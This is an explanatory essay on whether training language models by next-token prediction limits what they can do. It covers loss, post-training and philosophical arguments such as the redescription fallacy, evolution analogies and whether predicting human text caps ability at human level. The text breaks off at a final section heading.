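# Does being trained to predict the next token limit what an AI system can do?

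## What does it mean to train a system to predict the next token?

A large language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. These models are the core of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely used chatbots and software agents. Developers train them in stages, starting with next-token prediction. In this stage, they run a vast amount of existing text through the model and repeatedly adjust it so that it gives more probability to whatever actually came next. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's statistical studies of language in 1948 and 1951.

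Many people conclude from this first stage that language models cannot plan, reason strategically or find anything new. Whether they are right depends partly on what the training consists of and what "next-token predictor" describes.

### Tokens, loss and weights

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Many are whole words and others are fragments. Token boundaries need not match units of meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024). The older GPT-3 receives 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models struggled with long sums.

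Any text can be turned into training examples for next-token prediction. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (May 2026), the blogger Boris the Brave splits the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" into pairs: "The" with "cat", "The cat" with "sat", "The cat sat" with "on", and so on. Each pair consists of a context and the token that followed it in the text. The training distribution is the population of texts from which developers draw these pairs. For current models, it includes encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and a lot of computer code. Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

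For each context the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A textbook example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, starts from the words "So long and thanks for". A model might then give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training needs a number for how good such a forecast was, and that number is the loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

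The general formula, cross-entropy, compares the model's probabilities with a "correct" distribution over the whole vocabulary. That distribution puts 1 on the token that came next and 0 on all the others, so only the term for that token remains, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) show.

Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 4.61 at a probability of 0.01, 0.11 at 0.9, and zero at 1. The loss on this example doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other tokens.

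The losses on successive tokens add up to something larger. A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the earlier ones, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes out as

p(x₁, …, x_K) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_K | x₁, …, x_{K−1})

Logarithms turn products into sums. If a model gives two consecutive tokens probabilities of 0.25 and 0.9, the pair has a probability of 0.225, and −ln 0.225 is about 1.5 nats, the sum of the two separate losses. Lowering the total loss on a document therefore means raising the probability the model gives the whole document. "Next token" describes how that loss is calculated, one token at a time.

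The model's behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. They start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, spreading probability evenly gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly up or down. An optimizer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with new text. Whatever ends up inside the network comes from these small steps, and no one writes in rules of grammar or facts about chess.

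During this training, the context always contains the true earlier tokens, even where the model gave them almost no probability. This is called teacher forcing.

### Generating text

A model that predicts text can also be used to generate it. In autoregressive generation, a program runs the model on the text so far, picks a token using the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the program picks "all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 as the next word after "So long and thanks for all". Each prediction depends on the tokens already picked, even if they were poor choices, because there is no true text to replace them with. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The rule for picking tokens is chosen separately from the model. A program can always take the most likely token, draw at random in proportion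 to the probabilities, or flatten the probabilities before drawing to get more variety.

A base model has had only next-token training, and it can be odd to use. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper ran the base version of GPT-2, a small, old model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of naming Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper grants that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, and a better one would presumably have invented less. But the failure to answer has a different cause. In ordinary text, a phrase like that is probably followed by more about that president, and only sometimes by an answer.

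A base model that doesn't answer a bare question can sometimes answer it in a different context. Jurafsky and Martin format a question as a quiz: "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:". One would then expect the most likely next token to be "Charles", followed by "Darwin". A capability is something a system can reliably do under some realistic way of using it, so a bare question is a poor test of what a base model can do.

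### Training after prediction

Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after the base model is finished. It usually opens with instruction tuning, in which they continue training on a collection of questions and commands, each with a suitable response. An earlier draft by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, gives the motive: "there are limits to how much can be expected" from a model whose only objective was to predict words. It is tempting to picture the result as a base model with a layer of manners on top. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues against that picture. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so what comes out is a different set of probabilities and not the old set behind a filter. (Products often do have filters too, but those are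 separate programs.)

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that departs furthest from prediction. The model writes a complete response, a scoring procedure grades it, and the optimizer makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's rankings of different answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check on the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes pretraining and reinforcement learning as short loops of code that look almost alike. Both end by making some token more likely after the tokens before it. Pretraining does this because the token occurred in an existing text, while reinforcement learning does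 it because the model produced the token in a sequence that received a high reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a successful approach to a problem more likely even if no training text contains it, though how much ability this adds in practice is an empirical question.

### Four things that "next-token predictor" can describe

The phrase "predict the next token" covers four separate facts about a system such as ChatGPT. Arguments about the system's limits often shift from one of these facts to another.

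The training objective is the quantity that a model is trained to reduce or increase. For a base model, the objective is the loss above, and "next-token predictor" is a fair description. For a chatbot, the term describes the first part of the training but leaves out the reinforcement learning.

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a program picks one and repeats the process. Post-training doesn't change this format. McGoldrick writes that a post-trained model keeps the "shape" of a next-token predictor, although it no longer learns only from existing text. Piper writes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, while Lin writes that each call to the model inside such a product "still consists of next-token prediction". Both claims are correct despite their apparent contradiction, because Piper is describing how the models were trained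 and Lin is describing what they output.

The objective and format don't determine the computation inside the model, meaning whatever happens between the text going in and the probabilities coming out. An n-gram model, an older statistical method, estimates the next word from counts of which words followed the last one or two in its corpus. A transformer, the network design behind today's models, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, where a mechanism called self-attention weighs the relevance of each earlier token. Both output a distribution over next words, and the same loss formula can be used to score both. Similarly, chess programs all output one move at a time, whether they looked the move up in a table of openings or searched through millions of positions. To find out what a language model computes, researchers have to test it or examine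 its internals.

The deployed system is the product that people use. It combines the model with standing instructions, search tools, stored notes, and software that can run the model's output as a command and paste the result into the next context. These additions can change results a great deal without changing the model's weights. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of factual questions on which GPT-4 was 32.6 to 49.0 percent more accurate with retrieved documents in its context than without them. A limit on what the model can recall unaided therefore doesn't necessarily limit the product.

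### The inference from training to limits

Some people argue that because a language model learned by predicting the next token of human text, it cannot plan ahead, reason strategically or come up with anything new. Boris the Brave complains of hearing the same argument applied to whichever task the speaker has in mind.

People with technical expertise draw this inference, or something close to it. In 2026 Federico Nanni, a senior research data scientist at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told Live Science for *'Not how you build a digital mind'* that the step-by-step reasoning some models write out before answering was "just next-token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought", and added: "There's only so far you can push this architecture." The first remark fits the output format, but the second is a claim about what the computation inside can ever achieve, and it needs separate support.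 In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The Atlantic* that language models write "by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word and not by thinking. According to Piper, Harper has since promoted the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment, which turns a description of the mechanism into a forecast about what the systems will be able to do.

A related argument is that the limit comes from the training data, not the objective. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained "on language alone" will never approximate human intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes them with some sympathy in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). If they are right, any system trained only on text would have this limit, whatever its objective, but a next-token predictor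 trained on video or robot sensor readings might not.

Two other disputes tend to get mixed in with this one. The first is whether language by itself is enough to give a system any grasp of what its words are about, a question Mitchell raises. The second is about consciousness. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt quality of experience, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. An outside observer could in principle describe access consciousness completely. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly need neither kind, and does not claim that AI systems feel anything.

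Both questions are serious, but neither is about capability. Block also devised a thought experiment, published in 1981, that shows the difference. It describes a machine that stores a reply, composed in advance by a very large team of people, to anything an examiner might say. Its conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers would deny that the machine is intelligent, yet it would pass every examination that takes the form of a conversation. Similarly, someone who holds that a language model's words mean nothing to it and that it has no inner life would still need a separate argument to show that it must lose at strategy games or can never prove a new theorem.

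## Does a limit on ability follow from the training objective?

People usually state the inference from training to limits in a single sentence, which hides how much it assumes. Written out for a base model, it looks like this:

1. Developers trained the model to do one thing, which is to predict the next token.
2. A system trained to do one thing can do only that thing.
3. Predicting the next token does not involve planning, strategic reasoning or discovery.
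4. Therefore the model cannot plan, reason strategically or discover anything.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is true of a base model, though incomplete for a chatbot. Premise 2 usually goes unstated, but the argument needs it, because premise 1 only describes how the model was trained and by itself implies nothing about what the model can do now.

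Premise 3 is also less obvious than it sounds. In *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophy paper about arguments against machine minds, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that "next-token prediction on broad data" describes many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic. Prediction is therefore more like an exam format, in which an examiner can set almost any problem, than a single skill. A model may fail to learn reasoning from such examples, but being trained to predict is no reason to think it must.

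Taken literally, premise 2 is easy to refute. Piper, in The Argument, asked a chatbot for text that would be grammatical but very surprising in context, and got it, even though next-token training rewards only likely continuations. The chatbot had also been through post-training, which weakens the example a little. But most people who rely on premise 2 would put it more carefully. They might mean any of three claims, which need separate answers: that the model merely predicts tokens, that prediction is what the model is for, or that training can only have put into the model what helps it predict.

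### "It merely predicts tokens"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common mistake of concluding that a system lacks some mental capacity just because its workings can be described in lower-level, less impressive terms. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because its activity is a collection of neurons firing. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave out how the parts are organized, which harmony and thought depend on.

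True descriptions of this kind are often useful. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), for example, defines a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token. The definition appears in a chapter on building software around these machines so that they solve specific tasks.

Arguments from a low-level description can be valid, but according to Millière and Buckner, they need evidence that a system fitting the description is inherently incapable of the thing in question. For example, an n-gram model that looks only at the previous two words must give identical predictions for any two texts that end in the same two words. "The key to the old cabinet" should continue with "is" and "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are", but both end in "old cabinet", so the model must make the same prediction for both. More training text cannot fix this. The limit follows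 from the description because the description specifies what information the model can use. "Predicts the next token" doesn't specify this, since it applies equally to the n-gram model and to a transformer that can use thousands of earlier words.

Millière and Buckner list the evidence that bears on such disputes: a model's architecture, objective, size, training data and behavior, and experiments on its internal workings. The first four are available before anyone trains or tests the model, but they argue that these are often not enough, because what a network can do depends on what it learned during training.

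*Deflating Deflationism* addresses the word "merely" by arguing that one explanation makes another unnecessary only if the two compete and the simpler one is better. Most people accept that the same human action can be explained in terms of neurons and in terms of beliefs, and that the first explanation doesn't cancel the second. Someone who thinks that "it's just predicting tokens" cancels "it's reasoning" has to explain why machines are different.

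The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use with children, Sally leaves a marble in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Suppose a language model answers correctly. If it relied on superficial pattern matching, it should fail when someone rewrites the story, but if it has a general ability to track what people believe, it should still succeed. The description "it predicts the next token" fits both outcomes equally well, so it gives no reason to expect failure.

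The paper does acknowledge that training history sometimes undercuts a conclusion. A model trained on countless human descriptions of pain will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so its reports are poor evidence of feeling. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a correct proof of a new theorem, because producing such a proof is the ability in dispute.

One reader replied to Piper that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions. This is right as a description of the output format. The reader separately asked where the flood of new software is if these systems are so good at programming. Unlike the description, that question is about what the systems can do, and evidence can answer it.

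### "Prediction is its function"

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, influentially argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that prediction is what these models really do. Shanahan gives the example of a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, Shanahan argues, the user has asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. Shanahan also considers the objection that solving unfamiliar reasoning problems must take more than next-token prediction, and replies that it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does".

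Two of Shanahan's points hold up well. One is that assigning a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan reserves knowledge in the full sense for creatures that can check their beliefs against a shared world. The other is that a theorem prover is trustworthy because each step it computes mirrors a valid step of logic, while nothing guarantees this for a language model that writes out an argument.

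But neither point implies a limit on what a model can do. The same paper grants that next-token prediction is enough to solve, if unreliably, reasoning problems the model has never seen, and calls this the noteworthy fact. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reductionist reading of the 2022 paper outright. That paper said that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and Shanahan would now write "cast as". He meant to urge care with words like "belief", not to support a low view of the systems' abilities.

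The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) criticize the 2022 paper in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They begin by asking why the reduction should stop at tokens. At a lower level the model is only multiplying and adding numbers, yet hardly anyone calls it "just a number cruncher". The natural answer is that developers adjusted the numbers for the purpose of predicting the next token, and that purpose gives the system its function. On this account, a thing's function is what people designed or selected it to do.

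Functions defined this way can change. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when the manufacturer added colors and molds after children began playing with it. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has apparently never reworked the basic product for that use, so by the paper's standard it remains "just a water displacer". The paper argues that language models resemble Play-Doh because post-training optimizes them to answer questions and give advice, so they have functions beyond prediction.

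The argument succeeds as an argument about what to call these systems. WD-40 is a more useful example for the question of ability, because it lubricates hinges whatever its designers intended. A thing's function determines what counts as working properly, not everything it can do. So even if prediction were a language model's only function, as it arguably is for a base model, its capabilities would still be an open question.

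*Are language models rational?* (2024) presents a subtler argument, based on the function of a model's internal states. If their job is to capture the training data, they are correct when they do that well, even if they misrepresent the world. A simple but false picture of the world could sometimes do that job better than a complicated true one. This is a reason to check what a model says. But the argument is about how to judge internal states, and a system can do a great deal with states that aren't judged by whether they are true. For example, sailors crossed oceans using astronomy that put the Earth at the center of the universe.

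Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's second argument is about explanation. They compare the "just next token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view point to genes that spread extra copies of themselves while disrupting the genome they belong to. To follow such a case, a biologist has to track selection on both the gene and the whole genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units (such as organisms) whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed. Likewise, a language model's output is made of tokens, but the quality of an answer depends on how they fit together.

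Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models are next-token predictors, so any explanation of how their abilities differ has to include what each one learned.

The paper is less convincing when it treats the model's attention mechanism as a sign that the model has learned the larger structure of language. Attention gives a model access to information about earlier tokens, but only tests of the model can show what it does with that information.

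Shanahan's 2022 paper contains a thought experiment that separates a model's abilities from its training objective. A network starts by producing random tokens, and an astronomical number of human raters reward anything meaningful over geological amounts of time. Fragments such as "the cat" would become more common, then phrases, then sentences. Eventually the network would have abilities comparable to those of a model trained on text, without ever having been trained to predict text. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that made it.

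### "Training keeps only what lowers the loss"

Premise 2 is most defensible as the claim that training can build into a model only what helps it predict. This is nearly true, since any mechanism in the network is there because it lowered the loss or arose alongside something that did. But to derive a limit on ability from this claim, one must also know what lowers the loss on human text, and the objective doesn't specify that.

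Training a model to predict the next token can reward it for learning to add, even though addition isn't part of the loss formula. Suppose some training texts contain sums of two six-digit numbers, followed by the answers. There are about 1.8 million possible answers. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 14.4 nats on the answer, while one that could add would have a loss near zero. Memorizing the answers would also work for sums that appear in the training data, but there are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers. Written out with their answers, they would take up more than Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens. For nearly all such sums, then, a model needs a procedure for adding to get a low loss.

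Training to predict the next token doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to add long numbers. Long sums are rare in ordinary text, so learning to add them lowers the average loss very little, and a small network may lower its loss more by using its weights for something else. Training might also produce a shortcut that gets the first digits right but is unreliable on the rest. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a particular model can add.

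The same reasoning applies to less tidy subjects. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting a text can infer what its writer probably believes and wants, even if it was trained only on documents. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2023) gives the example of conversations about the New York subway, which a system with a robust model of the subway would predict better than one without. He argues more generally that "good enough" optimization of prediction, over a broad enough range of possible models, ought to lead to robust models of the world. He treats whether existing systems meet those two conditions as an empirical question.

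### The comparison with evolution

Chalmers supports this reasoning with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants. It produced creatures that can see, fly and model the world internally because these abilities helped maximize fitness, even though a critic might say that maximizing fitness is all organisms do. Likewise, minimizing prediction error in training may produce processes that are nothing like matching strings of text.

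Scott Alexander developed the comparison in a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The post responds to readers of Piper's article who felt that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on token prediction. Alexander writes that evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a math problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can even choose celibacy.

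Alexander then calls the analogy "slightly off" because it mixes up two levels of optimization. The genome has no room for everything a person needs to know, such as the vocabulary of a native language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when they are wrong. In the corrected analogy, next-token prediction corresponds to this kind of learning, and evolution corresponds to the company that designs the AI system.

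| Level | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimization | Evolution, selecting for reproduction | Companies, designing for profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sense data | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world, methods such as long addition | Probably similar in kind |
| Underlying machinery | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of numbers in the network |

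As an example from the bottom row, Alexander cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited length. This is next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. To predict it correctly, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Anthropic's researchers found that it represents this count as a position on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space. It then compares the count with the expected line length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another, a method nobody could have inferred from the training objective.

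The corrected version depends on an influential but unsettled theory of the brain, and Alexander calls the match between the two kinds of prediction close but not exact. The simpler version, which uses evolution, needs only the historical fact that a process with a single narrow criterion produced abilities that were not part of that criterion. This fact is enough to refute premise 2 as a general principle.

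Reinforcement learning parallels evolution closely enough that one description can fit both. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber describe a simple learner that picks responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. Reading the weights as shares of a population and success as fitness turns this into a description of natural selection. They extend the point to next-token training, where it fits less well because the text supplies the right token and the optimizer raises its probability directly, whereas the simple learner has to try a response to find out whether it succeeds.

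Evolution and next-token training differ in other ways too. An organism's actions affect what happens to it next, but under teacher forcing, a base model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next. Shanahan notes that the bare model "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". Evolution may therefore reward skill at acting and recovering from mistakes more directly than next-token training does.

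Evolution and training also have different criteria for success. Organisms compete against rivals that keep improving, in a physical world that contains far more than any of them has discovered. An eye could evolve because there was light to detect. A base model's loss depends on a fixed collection of text, nearly all of it written by people. How much ability training can reward therefore depends on what is in that text, and can't be inferred from the history of life.

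### What the objective leaves open

Showing that an argument is invalid doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Language models could have severe limits for reasons that premise 2 gets wrong or leaves out, such as their architecture, their data or the way gradient descent searches. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) shows that a next-token predictor can fail even on the kind of problem it was trained on. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, sorts the claims behind "stochastic parrot", a label for language models as systems that stitch words together without regard to meaning. One claim is that a model's apparent competence is a brittle by-product of optimization and will collapse on unfamiliar problems. The post observes that the extreme form of this claim would count against human reasoning too, since evolution and development also shaped it. Researchers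 can test the moderate form by giving models unfamiliar problems.

The training objective doesn't guarantee abilities either, though enthusiasts sometimes argue that it does. They reason that predicting text perfectly would require understanding everything the text is about, so a model trained to predict text will come to understand everything. But training can't always produce an ability that would lower the loss. For example, a model that could foresee lottery draws would have a lower loss on newspaper pages that print the winning numbers, but no training run will produce one. Evolution doesn't support the enthusiasts' argument either, because selection for reproduction led to bacteria as well as to people who can do algebra, over the same few billion years.

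## Does predicting human text stop rewarding skill at the human level?

People wrote nearly all the text that base models learn from, so many skeptics think that a model that predicted this text perfectly would have only the abilities of the people who wrote it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with someone making this argument at a party. ("GPT-N" stands for any future model in OpenAI's GPT series.) According to this argument, a model could predict the text just by modeling the humans who typed it. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the genome isn't in the text, and a model can predict the text equally well without knowing it. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician can find.

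Specialists hold versions of this view too. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods for training a system to copy an expert, describes such a system as "not in general intended to outperform the expert". According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, skeptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expect ever closer approximations of existing human knowledge, but no leap to general intelligence.

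### Predicting a writer and being one

In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting what a writer will put next can take more ability than being that writer. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. The writer can choose the primes and multiply them, but a predictor has to factor the product, which is much harder when the primes are large.

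For example, someone compiling a list of products and their prime factors can pick 83 and 97, multiply them and write "8051, 83, 97". A model reading the line from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it to predict 83, which is harder than multiplying.

A model that spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes would have a loss of ln 21, or about 3.04 nats, on the number 83, while a model that could factor 8051 would have a loss near zero. Partial skill also lowers the loss. Suppose the list always puts the smaller prime first. That prime can't be above 89, because the square root of 8051 is about 89.7, or below 83, because the largest two-digit prime is 97 and 8051 ÷ 97 = 83. A model that could work out only these bounds would split its probability evenly between 83 and 89, the only primes in that range, and have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Once 83 has appeared,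 the model can get 97 by division.

The loss therefore keeps falling as the model gets better at factoring, well beyond the skill the writer used. Yudkowsky grants that GPTs won't manage this factoring for primes of any significant size. The example shows only that the writer's ability doesn't limit what the loss rewards.

Another example uses hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters. Cryptographers design them so that nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. Anyone can run a phrase through one and post the string followed by the phrase. To predict the phrase from the string, however, a model would have to reverse the function.

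Ordinary documents can be just as hard to predict. Researchers writing the results section of a paper know the results because they ran the experiment, but a model has to predict them from the description of the method. One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that people who could do this wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. The post's own example is a collection of games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The person who uploaded the games may play badly, but a model would have to play at Stockfish's level to predict them well. The post suggests thinking of the internet's text as a product of the whole universe, not only of the people who typed it.

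Predicting human mistakes can reward skill beyond the human level. A base model has a low loss on a person's error only if it assigned that error a high probability. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows you well enough to play you on stage, including your mistakes. She can get them right without being as error-prone as you are.

Commenting on the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post, BabyBeluga described skilled Google engineers who believed that even huge networks "have to cap out at human-level intelligence" because the internet is at that level. They dropped the belief when they heard the hash example. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the AGI Friday newsletter, says its writer was confused about the same point for a long time.

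### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed in the comments that text prediction has no human-level cap, but rejected this comparison. He argued that part of what a brain does is predict its sensory input, and that this task is just as open-ended if there is no limit on how well the brain must do it. His example was a friend who helped analyze the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a predictive model of a vast number of particle collisions. Kulveit concluded that humans and GPTs differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their resources, but not in the difficulty of the abstract task.

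Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing the task with human ability, and that being human isn't enough to solve it. A later LessWrong reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called this a retreat from a bold claim to a safe one. That seems a fair criticism of the wording, but the safe claim is enough to answer the ceiling argument.

The bolder claim matters more for Yudkowsky's inference that GPTs would be unlikely to think the way humans do. Kulveit thought they might or might not. The simplest way to predict a person's systematic error is often to repeat the reasoning that produced it, which would push a model toward thinking like a human. But predicting random errors might take more data and computation than any realistic system could have.

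### Rewarding a skill doesn't guarantee it

The most important objection is that knowing what the loss rewards does little to predict what a model will learn. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system that wins a third of its games is just guessing, and the difficulty of perfect play is no measure of that system's ability.

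In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a skeptical reader made the same point about language models. That reader saw no reason to think that existing architectures, at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of data, could predict text well enough for the hard examples to matter. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky was only rebutting people who say that a system trained on human text can never surpass humans. Both are right, because the examples refute the claim of impossibility but don't show that such a system will surpass humans.

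An experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can fail to learn a skill that its training rewards. It used a row of cells, each on or off, that all change together according to a fixed rule called rule 30. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbors. Applying the rule is easy, but computer scientists believe that reversing it is hard. The researchers applied it eight times and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, or the first from the last. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forward, but not when predicting backward. A model that learned to reverse the rule would have had a lower loss, but training didn't produce one.

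How often a skill is useful also matters, as it does with adding long numbers. If a line like "8051, 83, 97" appeared once in every million tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.000003 nats per token. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes larger models as picking up narrower and less common abilities as they get closer to the distribution of human text. Tiny differences in average loss can therefore hide large differences in ability, and the paper gives elementary arithmetic as an example. So a nearly flat loss curve doesn't show whether a model is still learning anything important.

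Christiano also asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict what a person would say, or the reasoning it produces by predicting it. The loss formula can't settle this, but one could compare two ways of forecasting how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the story, and use the conclusion. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

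When Christiano wrote this in 2023, each method seemed better in some ways. Models had absorbed knowledge about news stories that people lack, but having models copy human reasoning seemed the best way to use them for most economically valuable work. Christiano agreed that a model close to perfect prediction would itself have to be much smarter than a human, but expected AI to transform the world well before that point.

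If a model's ability comes mostly from copying human reasoning, it can keep improving by copying better writers until it matches the best of them. After that, further progress has to come from somewhere else and might be slower. So even if the ceiling argument is wrong about what is possible, it could be roughly right about where progress from human text alone gets harder.

### Why a perfect predictor would still write like a person

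Suppose training did produce a perfect predictor, whose probabilities always matched the true frequencies of what comes next. If someone gave it the opening of a chess game between two beginners and sampled each later move from its probabilities, the result would be a beginners' game. If beginners in some position lose their queen 40 percent of the time, the model gives the moves that lose it a combined probability of 40 percent, because any other figure would raise its average prediction loss. Working out that figure might take great skill, but the sampled moves wouldn't show that skill.

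An EA Forum commenter called titotal concluded from this, under Yudkowsky's post, that a far more advanced GPT trained on every human chess game would use its capacity to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. titotal expected Stockfish, a chess engine built to win, to crush it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games name the winner first, a user can start a new game with a line stating that White wins. The model should then write moves that fit a White victory, and Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level. titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

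A small calculation suggests that titotal has a point. Suppose that in some position players choose the good move half the time. They win 60 percent of the games in which they choose it and 30 percent of the others. The good move then appears in 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or two thirds, of the games they win. Telling the model in advance that the player will win therefore raises its rate of good moves in this position from 50 to 67 percent. A gain like this can recur at every move, but the model still misses the good move here a third of the time. A perfect predictor of these games would also never choose a move that none of the players would make.

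A model can show more skill when the context implies a more capable source. The model that learned to predict "8051, 83, 97" will factor a new number if a user presents it as the next product on the list. If a model had learned Stockfish's games well, a heading that announces a game between two Stockfish engines would get it to play at that level. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested prompting a future model with a line announcing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. This is less promising because a perfect predictor would continue with whatever usually follows such a line, and at the time that was presumably a mistaken proof, a joke or fiction.

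Developers can also change what they train the model on. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* holds that predicting human text requires only a limited set of abilities, but adds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could take models far beyond human imitation. Another commenter on the GPT-N post warned that if the training score comes from human raters, their intelligence will limit the improvement, though an automatic check of whether an answer is correct has no such limit. The LessWrong reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the question of models trained only on human text "academic" by 2024, because developers were already using many other kinds of training.

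### Chess models trained on weak players

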